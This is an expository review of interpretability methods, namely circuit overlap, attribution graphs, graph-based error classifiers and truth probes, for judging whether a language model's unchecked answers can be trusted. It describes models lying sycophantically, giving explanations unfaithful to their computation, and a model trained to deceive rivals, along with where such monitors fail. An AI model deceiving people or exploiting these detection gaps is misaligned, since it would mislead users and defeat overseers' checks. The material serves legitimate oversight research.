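Low overlap may mean that the model has several mechanisms for the task, as Chen and colleagues believe. Each of their circuits does the task with everything else switched off, and repeated searches keep finding new edges. They argue that the circuits are active in normal operation, unlike the backup heads that earlier researchers found, which take over when the main heads fail. But they tested the circuits by switching off at least 96% of the edges, which is far from normal operation.

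Each circuit may instead be a partial description of one mechanism. Suppose ten neurons each hold a slightly noisy copy of the same estimate and the network averages them. Any three might be enough to get nearly every answer right, so two searches could return sets of three with no neuron in common, but it would be odd to call these two mechanisms. The copying results fit this picture well, and so does a result from GPT-2, where the two circuits for the names task shared only 4.1% of their edges but 64% of their components.

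Makou and colleagues claim less than their title suggests. They distinguish between unstable searches, several minimal circuits that do the same job, and a model that contains several independent pathways. They regard the first two as established. They say that their results are consistent with the third but do not demonstrate it, and that testing for it would require targeted ablation of several circuits.

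One version of that experiment would start with two circuits of equal size, leave their shared edges in place, and remove other edges from the full model:

1. Remove all the edges that belong only to the first circuit.
2. Restore them, and remove all those that belong only to the second.
3. Restore them, and remove half of each.

If the circuits are separate mechanisms, the model should still perform the task in steps 1 and 2, which each leave one mechanism intact, but fail in step 3, which damages both. If the edges are interchangeable parts of one mechanism, all three steps should reduce performance by about the same amount, because each removes the same number of edges.

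Chen and colleagues' results come close to step 1. Removing all 1,158 edges of the first circuit reduced accuracy to 46%, slightly worse than guessing, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. This counts against two independent mechanisms, but it isn't decisive, because the removal included the 96 shared edges, which both circuits may need, and because the search had rewarded circuits whose removal stops the model from doing the task.

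For an unchecked answer, it would be more useful to look for questions on which the two circuits give different answers when run alone, as the two paths do about Sydney. In the Sydney case, removing path B changes the network's answer from yes to no, which shows that path B determined that answer. If a wide search found no such questions, it would matter much less which circuit the model had used.

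If a model has several mechanisms for a task, people would have to find and vet all of them before a match could certify an answer, and the results so far don't show how to tell when the search is complete. If each circuit is instead a partial description, a departure from the vetted one is weak evidence of an anomaly, because ordinary answers will often seem to use different edges. A match would not be conclusive either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that components outside a circuit may handle unusual cases, and an unchecked question is quite likely to be such a case.

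A user could run the vetted circuit alone on the new question and compare its output with the full model's. They would not need to know which mechanism produced the model's answer. In the hemisphere network, path A would output "no" for Sydney, and the disagreement would raise an alarm. If the two outputs agreed, the user would know that a method they had inspected gave the same answer, whichever path the model had relied on. This works only if the circuit is reliable on the new question. Makou and colleagues cite earlier work in which the best-known circuit for the names task failed systematically on some harmless inputs.

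## Comparing attribution graphs

A circuit describes how a model performs a task in general, but deciding whether to trust an unchecked answer requires knowing how the model reached that answer. An attribution graph shows which features were active on a single prompt, which contributed to which others, and how they led to the next word. If the graph for an unchecked answer closely matched the graphs for answers that people had checked and traced, that would be evidence that one mechanism produced them all.

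### Building a graph for one prompt

The usual method comes from Anthropic, where Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, applied it to an 18-layer language model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku. It has five steps:

1. Train a readable substitute for the model's MLP blocks. This substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder, has up to tens of millions of features, and training rewards it for reproducing the blocks' outputs with few features active at a time. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.
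2. Run the original model on the prompt, record how much each attention head drew from each position in the text, and hold these attention patterns fixed from then on.
3. Measure the difference between what the MLP blocks output and what the substitute outputs. Add each difference back as an error node, a fixed contribution whose origin the graph does not explain.
4. Calculate how much each word of the prompt, active feature and error node contributed to each later feature and to the output.
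5. Remove the nodes and edges that had little influence on the output.

Holding attention fixed makes the contributions in step 4 add up simply. The edge from a feature s to a later feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is how active s is on this prompt and w(s→t) is how much each unit of that activity adds to the input of t. Suppose two features have activities of 4 and 2, with w equal to 0.5 and 1.5. Their edges then have weights of 2 and 3. If an error node contributes another 1, the total input to t is 6, and readable features account for five-sixths of it.

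For step 5, Ameisen and colleagues add up the strengths of all the paths from a node to the output, where a path's strength is the product of the strengths of its edges. On one prompt, their default setting kept 55 nodes and gave a completeness score of 0.70. This score is roughly the share of the inputs to important nodes that the graph still accounts for. Keeping 236 nodes raised it to 0.87.

Without error nodes, the largest substitute for the 18-layer model chose the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts. The original got all the test prompts right, but without being very confident. Error nodes supply whatever the substitute got wrong, so with them the outputs match exactly on the prompt under study. This match is therefore not evidence that the substitute works like the model.

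### Why the model looked where it did

An attribution graph that holds attention patterns fixed shows what information the attention heads moved, but not why they moved it from one position rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph for its answer, "B", led back to the letter B in the prompt and did not show how the model knew that 1945 was right. If the model had chosen B because of a hint elsewhere in the prompt, the graph might have looked much the same.

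*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) fills in part of this gap. A head's attention score depends on the activations at two positions, the one receiving information and the one it might receive it from. If we write the activations at each position as a sum of features, the score splits into one term for each pair of features, plus terms for what the features miss. In the question about the war, the important heads responded to a "correct answer" feature on option B. When the researchers suppressed this feature on option B and added it to another option, the model's answer changed.

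They also calculate how much each head contributed to each edge. Features several layers apart can be linked by a huge number of routes through different heads, so this method uses features at every layer and draws edges only between neighbouring layers. The drawback is that contributions through the MLP blocks no longer add up simply, and may hold only for that prompt. The method also does not fully explain the competition between positions. A head may attend more to one word because another word scored badly, and researchers still have to look for such cases by hand.

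### The same sum in another setting

Two-digit addition gives the clearest example of a recurring mechanism. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=", one path in the graph handles the last digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which works like an entry in an addition table and activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Another path estimates that the sum is near 92, and the two paths together give 95.

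Ameisen and colleagues tested this in the original model by reversing the sign of the features for a number ending in 6. The model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91, so the graph does not predict every effect exactly.

Anthropic's researchers then found the "6 + 9" feature active in texts with no plus sign. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where a period of about 39 minutes had begun at minute 6, so the next number should end in 5. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. The journal began in 1960, so a volume's year is its number plus 1959. The graph for this citation contained five features recognisable from the plain sums, and others for journals founded around 1960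 and for founding years ending in 0.

Suppressing the "6 + 9" feature changed the predicted year, mostly by affecting later features for the sum. Replacing it with the "9 + 9" feature changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. This is close to the evidence we would want for an unchecked answer, because people can check the plain sums and the intervention shows that part of the same mechanism determined the last digit of the year.

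The year's other digits depend on other features. If the model had wrongly placed the journal's founding in 1970, it would have used the same "6 + 9" feature correctly but added 36 to 1969 and given the wrong answer, 2005. The same features can also have different uses. When the model completes "(4 + 5) * 3 ==", its features for 4 + 5 push it towards answering 9, but they also feed the calculation that gives 27. A comparison therefore needs to include the connections between features as well as the features themselves.

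A model's explanation of how it got an answer may not match the computation that tracing finds, so asking the model can't replace tracing. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its answer to 36 + 59, it described carrying the one, although the graph had the same parallel paths as before. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) tests for such mismatches by tracing graphs for sentences of a model's written reasoning and comparing the graphs with the sentences.

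An intervention's success depends on which features it changes and how strongly. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They suppressed features linked to one state, amplified those linked to another, and checked whether the answer became the second state's capital. It did for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7% when they used random features from the same layers. The 72.8% figure comes from choosing the best combination of features and the best strength for each pair. With one standard setting, the figure was 31.4%.

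In three of the four subject areas, random features suppressed the original answer better than the chosen ones did. Suppressing an answer is therefore weak evidence that someone has found the mechanism behind it. Changing the answer to a specific one predicted in advance, as with 1998, is much stronger evidence.

### Scoring the overlap

A simple way to compare two graphs is to divide the weight they share by the weight they have between them. We first take the size of each edge's weight, ignoring its sign, and scale each graph so that its edges add up to 1. If edge e has weight g(e) in one graph and h(e) in the other, the overlap is

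J = Σ min(g(e), h(e)) / Σ max(g(e), h(e)),

with a weight of zero for a missing edge. Identical graphs score 1 and graphs with no common edge score 0.

Here are two invented graphs of four edges each, loosely based on the plain sum and the citation.

| Edge | Plain sum | Citation | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends in 6 → 6 + 9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 6 + 9 → sum ends in 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
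| Sum ends in 5 → output | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sum is near 92 → output | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Founded around 1960 → output | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

The overlap is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. But this assumes that both graphs use the same "6 + 9" feature. If the substitute had learned separate features for sums and for citations, the first two edges would no longer match, and the overlap would fall to 0.2/1.8, or about 0.11, even if the model itself did the same thing in both cases.

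This is a realistic worry. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders had even more specialised features. Researchers therefore group similar features, usually by hand. Birardi and Paulo automated this by measuring how each feature responded to a few related prompts and grouping features that responded to the same word in the same way. For the Dallas prompt, they sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups.

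Coarser groups make graphs look more alike, as Li and Subramani found for task circuits. When they counted whole heads and blocks, with one method, the circuits for any two tasks in the Gemma 2 models overlapped by 0.62 to 1.00. When they counted single neurons, the overlap was at most 0.19, except between two closely related science tests.

A score like J is also symmetric, so it can't show that one graph contains the other. Makou and colleagues found that circuits for copying rare words contained most of the edges used for common words, and worked better on common words than the common-word circuits did on rare words. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which the circuits for two versions of one task had an overlap of 0.46 but did not transfer equally well. Using the first version's circuit on the second reduced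 the score there from 93% to 39%. In the other direction, the score fell only from 108% to 96%, though this was still more than chance variation would explain.

It is also unclear what counts as a high score, since even repeated searches for one task's circuit find different circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) describes 330 searches with varied settings on one GPT-2 task. The searches selected 464 different edges in total, but only seven of these appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

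Two studies of circuits suggest controls. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares the overlap between two tasks' circuits with the overlap between circuits from two halves of the same task's data. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) compares 200 circuits for individual questions in GPT-2 Large and finds that pairs overlap much more than random sets of the same size. For an unchecked answer, we would also need to know how much two graphs overlap when different mechanisms give the same answer, which neither control measures.

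### Recognising wrong steps from their graphs

Other researchers use attribution graphs to predict whether an answer is wrong. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, studied the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They replaced each MLP block with its own transcoder, built a graph at the end of each reasoning step and summarised the graph in numbers of three sorts:

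- overall figures, such as how many features remain after pruning and how uncertain the model is about the next word
- the activity and influence of individual nodes, including the influence of error nodes, and how many active features each layer has
- the shape of the graph, such as its density, its busiest nodes and the shortest path from the prompt to the output

They then trained a gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, on steps labelled correct or incorrect. The tasks were evaluating logical and arithmetic expressions and solving school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. For the two expression tasks, they kept a label only if a larger language model and a program agreed on it. For GSM8K, they relied on the larger model and checked some of its labels by hand. They discarded all steps after the first error in a solution, because it is unclear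 whether a valid calculation from a wrong number should count as correct.

The comparison included five methods that use only the model's output probabilities and five that use its activations. The table gives the AUROC on each task.

| Method | Logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the ten other methods | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
| Graph classifier trained on logic | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
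| Graph classifier trained on arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| Graph classifier trained on GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| Graph classifier trained on all three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |

The graph classifier clearly beat the other methods on the task it was trained on. Two of these were probes, which did little better than guessing. But for two of the three tasks, the layer selected as the best to probe was the one that represents the words before the model has processed them, so these probes may not show how much activations can reveal.

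On arithmetic, removing the numbers about individual nodes lowered the AUROC to 0.883, while removing those about the graph's shape lowered it only to 0.909. The connections between features therefore contributed least, although a claim about a shared mechanism would depend on them.

Even the arithmetic classifier would raise many false alarms. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, it has to flag 37% of the correct ones. Only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps are wrong, so in 10,000 steps it would flag about 114 of the 120 wrong steps and 3,660 correct ones. But only about 0.1% of the steps it passed would be wrong.

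Training on one task seldom helped with another. This is the most important result for someone who has checked answers of one type and unchecked answers of another. Training on all three tasks worked well but required labelled errors from each.

Zhao and colleagues trace the graph from the end of a step, when the model has already written the result, so the graph may partly show how the model handles an error it can now read, as well as how it made the error. Tracing from the end of the previous step lowered the arithmetic score to 0.860, still well above the best rival method's score.

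Two interventions suggest that features in the graphs affect the model's errors rather than merely correlating with them. In one problem, Llama was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). After finding that 5 + 9 is 14, it multiplied 7 by 14. The classifier flagged this step, and Zhao and colleagues traced it to a last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When they set the feature to zero, the model added 14 and 7 first and got the right answer, 147. In another problem, the model had to negate 41 but subtracted it from −1 and got −42. When they strengthened a multiplication feature, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and got −41. These are two selected cases, and they do not present the method as a general way to fix errors.

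### When the evidence is in front of the model

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, applied the same idea to models that answer questions using retrieved documents. These models often give a wrong answer even though the documents contain the right one. For each of three question sets, they built graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct, using another language model to judge correctness. Each graph combines all the features at each word position, so an edge shows how much one word influenced another but not which features were responsible.

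The comparison used six measures: the longest path, the average number of connections per node, edge density, two measures of how groups of three nodes connect, and how strongly influence is concentrated in one node. Graphs of correct answers had longer paths, denser connections and more evenly spread influence. They also drew more on the middle layers. Qwen 3 8B showed similar differences. Harder questions might cause both more errors and some of these differences, so the differences don't necessarily show what went wrong.

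A classifier trained on the graphs of 250 correct and 250 incorrect answers from each question set was on average 11.53% more accurate than asking the model whether its own answer was right. The classifier wasn't compared with any other method, so the result doesn't show whether a graph is better than a simple probe.

Guo and colleagues also tried to correct errors on 667 questions whose documents mixed relevant and irrelevant passages. When the model answered wrongly, attention between the words of the question was weaker in the early layers. They strengthened this attention, weakened early attention to the documents, and in later layers strengthened the link between the question and the emerging answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers.

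Similar work has had weaker results. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that process both images and text, a classifier using graph structure separated hallucinated from correct outputs with an AUROC of 0.68, which it calls modest. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) analyses failures in instruction following, programming and mathematics, and finds no single structural measure that sorts them into clear groups.

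All these classifiers learn from labelled cases what the graphs of wrong answers tend to look like. A resemblance to those graphs can be a good reason to distrust an unchecked answer, but passing the classifier does not show that an answer came from a mechanism somebody has vetted. Suppose we replaced every feature in a graph with an unrelated one from the same layer and kept the activities and connections unchanged. Zhao and colleagues' summary numbers and Guo and colleagues' six measures would stay the same, but the overlap J with the original graph would be zero.

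The two claims also need different tests. Zhao and colleagues plotted the graphs in two dimensions and found that incorrect steps clustered densely within the wider range of correct ones. A detector fitted only to the correct steps in that plot would have no basis for flagging the errors as unusual.

### What a match can miss

Error nodes limit how much a matching graph can show. Suppose they supply 40% of the edge weight in each of two graphs, and every edge from a readable feature matches. The true overlap is 1 if the errors represent the same computation in both cases, and 0.6/1.4, or 0.43, if they represent entirely different computations. We can't determine which is right from the graphs, because an error node records only the size and direction of a discrepancy at one place in the model. Two error nodes at the same layer can therefore have the same label but represent different mechanisms.

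The problem is worst on unusual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source. Questions whose answers can't be checked are often unusual too, so comparing graphs could fail in the cases where it is needed.

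Pruning can create differences between graphs as well as hide them. If the cut-off is 0.05, an edge with a weight of 0.051 in one graph and 0.049 in the other stays only in the first. The edge adds 0.002 to the gap between the graphs before pruning, but 0.051 afterwards. Pruning can also discard many small contributions that matter together. It is therefore better to calculate the overlap before pruning and use the pruned graphs only for reading.

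Even an unpruned graph normally leaves out inactive features, which may be essential to the explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to decline a question, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. When the model makes up an answer about a name it only half recognises, it does so partly because those features were inactive. To find such features, a researcher has to know which ones to look for, or compare the prompt with a similar one on which they are active.

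The choice of transcoder also changes the graph. On one prompt about capital cities, the average path was 2.3 steps long with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. The per-layer graph included a path of length seven consisting only of features for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer graph reduced to features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues note that the simpler graph may be unfaithful if the model builds up the concept in stages. Findings about deep and shallow graphs, like those of Guo and colleagues, may therefore depend partly on the transcoder.

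An attribution graph built from the model's own neurons needs no trained substitute, but it is very large if it includes all of them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measures how much of the influence on the output passes through readable units when only 10 to 100 of them may be active. One family of transcoders did better than neurons by this measure and another did not, so a transcoder does not always give the more complete description.

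Ameisen and colleagues tested their substitute more directly by making the same change to it and to the original model. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The discrepancies grew with each further layer. Two graphs could therefore match because the substitute handles both prompts the same way, even though the original model handles them differently.

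Researchers can reduce this risk by intervening in the original model on both prompts. If replacing "6 + 9" with "9 + 9" changes the last digit from 5 to 8 in a checked sum, it should do the same in an unchecked one. Researchers can test this without knowing whether the original answer was right, because they only need to see how it changes. However, the test covers only the features they change, so a model with several circuits for the task could pass even if another circuit also affected the answer.

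## Probes trained on checked answers and applied to unchecked ones

Tracing and comparing graphs takes a lot of work for every answer, whereas a probe needs only activations that the model has already computed. The proposal is to train a probe to separate right answers from wrong ones on questions whose answers have been checked, then apply it to unchecked answers. If the probe still works on a new kind of question, the model apparently represents correctness the same way for both kinds. Concluding that the model also reached both kinds of answer the same way would be a further, more optimistic inference.

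A linear probe takes the list of activations h at one layer, usually at the last word of the text, and returns the probability

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Training picks the weights w and the constant b to minimise

(1/N) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where yᵢ is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and λ discourages large weights. If w is (2, −1), b is 0 and the activations are (1, 0.5), then w·h is 1.5 and p is about 0.82. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and researchers often call it a truth direction.

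Transfer means using the same w and b on a different kind of question. We can measure how well this works only if somebody knows the right answers to the second kind too. Mallen and colleagues give this as their reason for not testing probes on questions that human experts can't answer. Researchers instead simulate the problem by leaving the second set of answers out of training and using them only for scoring. A good score is evidence about questions nobody can answer only to the extent that those questions resemble the ones used in the test.

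### From easy questions to hard ones

In 2023, Mallen and colleagues ran an early test of this approach on the quirky models, which answer correctly for Alice and by a faulty rule for Bob. They trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested whether the probes could pick out the correct answers to Bob's hard ones. The best method had an average AUROC of 0.79. That is about three-quarters of the way from 0.53, the score of a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers, to 0.87, the score of one trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts.

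Probes on middle layers mostly kept tracking the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked Bob's answer. Using only easy examples, Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer where the probe did nearly as well as at its best layer. Someone with unchecked answers could follow the same rule, but in another model it might not pick a layer where the probe tracks the truth.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, got less encouraging results when the harder questions needed more steps. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", and similar statements listing five cities. A probe trained on the two-city statements scored only 0.57 on the five-city ones. A probe trained on five-city statements scored 0.82, so the information was available but the probe trained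 on easier statements did not detect it.

Poulis and colleagues think the model compares two facts when a statement lists two cities, and needs to count only when the list is longer. If they are right, transfer failed where the mechanism changed, as it should in a test for shared mechanisms. They also point out that statements with longer lists differ in surface features such as length, which may have contributed to the failure.

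### One truth direction or several

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct on seven sets of questions. The probes transferred reasonably well among three sets of factual questions, but poorly between those sets and questions about biology or mathematics. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where perpendicular directions score 0. When the probes were also trained to use few activations, most pairs shared less than 15% of those activations.

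Training on more varied data did not solve the problem. A probe trained on six of the sets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. Azizian and colleagues also could not build a good probe for the seventh set by combining the other six directions in the best proportions.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found much better transfer in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They used five kinds of statements: those true or false by definition, by empirical fact, by logic, within a work of fiction, or in ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

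The same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, in which the model drops its earlier answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. They did no better on what Ying and colleagues call expectation-inverted lying, in which the prompt asks for a dishonest person's statements, so a true statement defies expectations and counts as the lie. The failure on sycophantic lying is the most worrying for unchecked answers because, of all these cases, sycophantic answers are closest to those of the human-simulating reporter.

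A single probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on one domain often fails to find it. They therefore object to treating failed transfer as evidence that a model represents truth separately in each domain. A hypothetical model with two activations shows why this objection is right, and why the success of joint training is weaker evidence for a general truth direction than it seems. Each probe in this example is the difference between the average activations of true and false statements.

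| | Shared direction, misleading cue | No shared direction |
|---|---|---|
| Domain A, true and false statements | (1, 3) and (−1, −3) | (1, 0) and (−1, 0) |
| Domain B, true and false statements | (1, −3) and (−1, 3) | (0, 1) and (0, −1) |
| AUROC on B of a probe trained on A | 0 | 0.5 |
| Direction of a probe trained on both | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| AUROC of the joint probe on A and on B | 1 | 1 |

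In the first case, the first activation tracks truth in both domains. The second activation is a surface cue that correlates with truth in domain A and with falsehood in domain B. A probe trained on A relies mostly on the cue and ranks everything in B backwards, even though the two domains share a truth direction. In the second case, the domains share no truth direction, and the joint probe works because it adds two unrelated directions. We would see failed transfer followed by successful joint training in either case.

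Training on many other domains and testing on a new one is more informative, because misleading cues should tend to cancel out and leave any shared direction. Azizian and colleagues did this with six datasets, and the probes did not generalise well. Ying and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes trained on more than 40 datasets did. The two papers also measured different things. Azizian and colleagues predicted whether a model had answered correctly, which is the relevant task for an unchecked answer, while Ying and colleagues' five kinds of truth concern statements that somebody else had written.

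Further training can also weaken transfer. Probes trained on four of the ordinary kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of the 70B model, but 0.62 in the chat version trained from it. A probe tested on one version of a model may therefore need retesting on the next.

### Comparing probe directions

Ying and colleagues also looked for a measure of similarity between probes that would predict transfer. The plain cosine treats all directions in activation space alike, but activations vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along thousands of others. Their version weights each direction by how much the test activations vary along it:

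cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)),

where Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the test activations. Take the probes (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose plain cosine is 0. If the first activation has a variance of 9, the second has a variance of 1 and the two are uncorrelated, the weighted cosine is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. The probes disagree only about an activation that barely changes.

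The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer scores (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the plain cosine. Azizian and colleagues used the plain cosine, so some of the directions they describe as orthogonal may have been more alike in practice than they appeared. Their finding that transfer was poor does not depend on the cosine.

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test cases, which makes the figure of 0.98 less surprising. A probe trained on the test domain ranks those cases almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores correlate strongly with it will also rank them well. Computing the weighted cosine requires labels from the test domain, because one of the two probes is trained there. We can therefore use it to explain why transfer succeeded or failed between two checkable domains, but not to predict whether a probe will work on answers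 nobody can check.

### Layers, negation and instructions

Negated statements are a simple test of whether a probe detects truth. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and applied them to statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the probes were nearly perfect on the first kind but had an AUROC near 0 on the second, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. A probe that responds to whether a city and a country belong together would behave this way. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same statements worked on both kinds.

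This may help to explain some earlier disagreements. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that probes transferred better to negated statements in more capable models. Transfer failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B, succeeded on four in Llama 3.1 8B, and succeeded on all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, although they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. They probed Llama 3.1 8B at about layer 12. Poulis and colleagues found that, at that layer, a direction that reverses under negation still accounted for as much of the difference between true and false statements as one that does not. A later layer might have given better results.

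Bao and colleagues also found that probes trained on simple statements worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", and on answers to questions. As a control, they trained new probes on the 8B model with random weights, and these probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58. The same kinds of probe scored 1.0 on the trained model, so they were detecting something the model had learned.

The wording of the prompt also affects probes. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the truth directions for simple facts in some layers became almost perpendicular to those for the bare statements. The instruction sometimes helped. A probe trained on sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 scored 0.96 on simple facts without an instruction and 1.0 with one. Someone who trains a probe on checked answers therefore has to present unchecked ones in the same format, or the probe may fail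 because the prompt changed rather than because the model used a different mechanism.

### How much the wording explains

A probe might appear to read truth when it is really responding to words that tend to appear in true statements. To measure this, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on short runs of letters and words from each statement, without using a language model at all. The accuracy of such a classifier is a floor, and only the part of a probe's score above the floor can count as evidence about the model. The share of the available improvement that a probe achieves is

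(probe − floor)/(ceiling − floor),

where the ceiling is the best possible score.

Garg applied this to truth probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023. On statements about which of two numbers is larger, the floor set by a wording classifier was between 0.97 and 0.99, so a near-perfect probe trained and tested on such statements shows almost nothing about the model. A wording classifier trained on the number statements correctly judged 49% of Spanish–English translations, no better than guessing, while the published probes correctly judged 97%. The probes therefore achieved (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or 94%, of the possible improvement over the wording classifier.

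These results show that word patterns learned from the training statements don't explain the transfer, but the probes may still be detecting something other than truth. A model may also represent how familiar or typical a statement sounds, and true statements often sound more typical. A probe that detects typicality could transfer from numbers to translations, and Garg's classifiers would not detect this.

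A model's own answers can give probes further shortcuts, because correct answers may differ from wrong ones in length or style. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) tried to remove these shortcuts by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to predict whether that word was accurate. Right and wrong answers were each paired equally often with both words, so neither the answer nor the word alone could show whether the word was accurate. The table compares these balanced labels with ordinary labels of right and wrong. All the probes were trained on trivia questions from TriviaQA, and the scores are AUROCs.

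| Model | Labels | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Ordinary | 0.769 | 0.654 | 0.541 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Balanced | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.653 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ordinary | 0.752 | 0.694 | 0.642 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Balanced | 0.687 | 0.710 | 0.678 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Ordinary | 0.615 | 0.607 | 0.585 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Balanced | 0.732 | 0.678 | 0.573 |

On the two unfamiliar sets, probes trained on balanced labels did better than those trained on ordinary labels in five of six comparisons. In two of the models, they did worse on TriviaQA itself, as we would expect if ordinary labels let a probe learn shortcuts that work only on that set. But the two kinds of probe also use activations from different positions in the text, which may account for some of the difference.

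These probes are small neural networks, so they could still use answer length. If short answers are usually right, a network could predict that the added word is accurate whenever a short answer comes with "True" or a long one with "False". Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. A linear probe can't combine length and the added word in this way unless the model has already done so, which makes their linear results more informative, though weaker. The strongest linear method on TriviaQA scored between 0.56 and 0.70 on the unfamiliar sets.

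*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) tested probes on medical questions, changing one thing at a time. The probes averaged 0.775 on exam questions in textbook style. Rewriting the questions as clinical notes, patients' questions or informal chat lowered this by about 0.10, while testing on new medical specialties lowered it by only 0.03. Switching to a second collection of exam questions lowered it by 0.12, and switching to a third lowered it by 0.21, to near chance. Rewriting the third collection's questions in the style of the first did not help. By elimination, Mishra and colleagues suspect that the way the third collection's wrong answers were written caused the drop.

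They also found that the probabilities the probes output were unreliable. For one model, the best cut-off between right and wrong ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style. AUROC does not reveal this problem, and choosing a new cut-off requires labelled examples, which nobody has for unchecked answers.

### Labels that agree on every checked answer

Even a probe that ignores wording may detect something other than truth. Mallen and colleagues noted that a probe trained on Alice's prompts could learn to detect either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, because the two are the same for Alice. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this "perfect aliasing" and tests it with a game. The prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival.

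In conversations with allies, the answer the game requires is always the true value, so labels for one are also labels for the other. The required answer is always the opposite of the true value when the conversation is with a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B until it deceived rivals every time, then fitted probes at the final layer using only conversations with allies. In conversations with rivals, these probes had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true value, which is equivalent to 0.994 for the false answer.

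The model still represented the true value. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation recovered it perfectly, although they also had about twice as many examples. But training them required true labels for cases in which the model was deceiving somebody, and people don't have those labels for unchecked answers.

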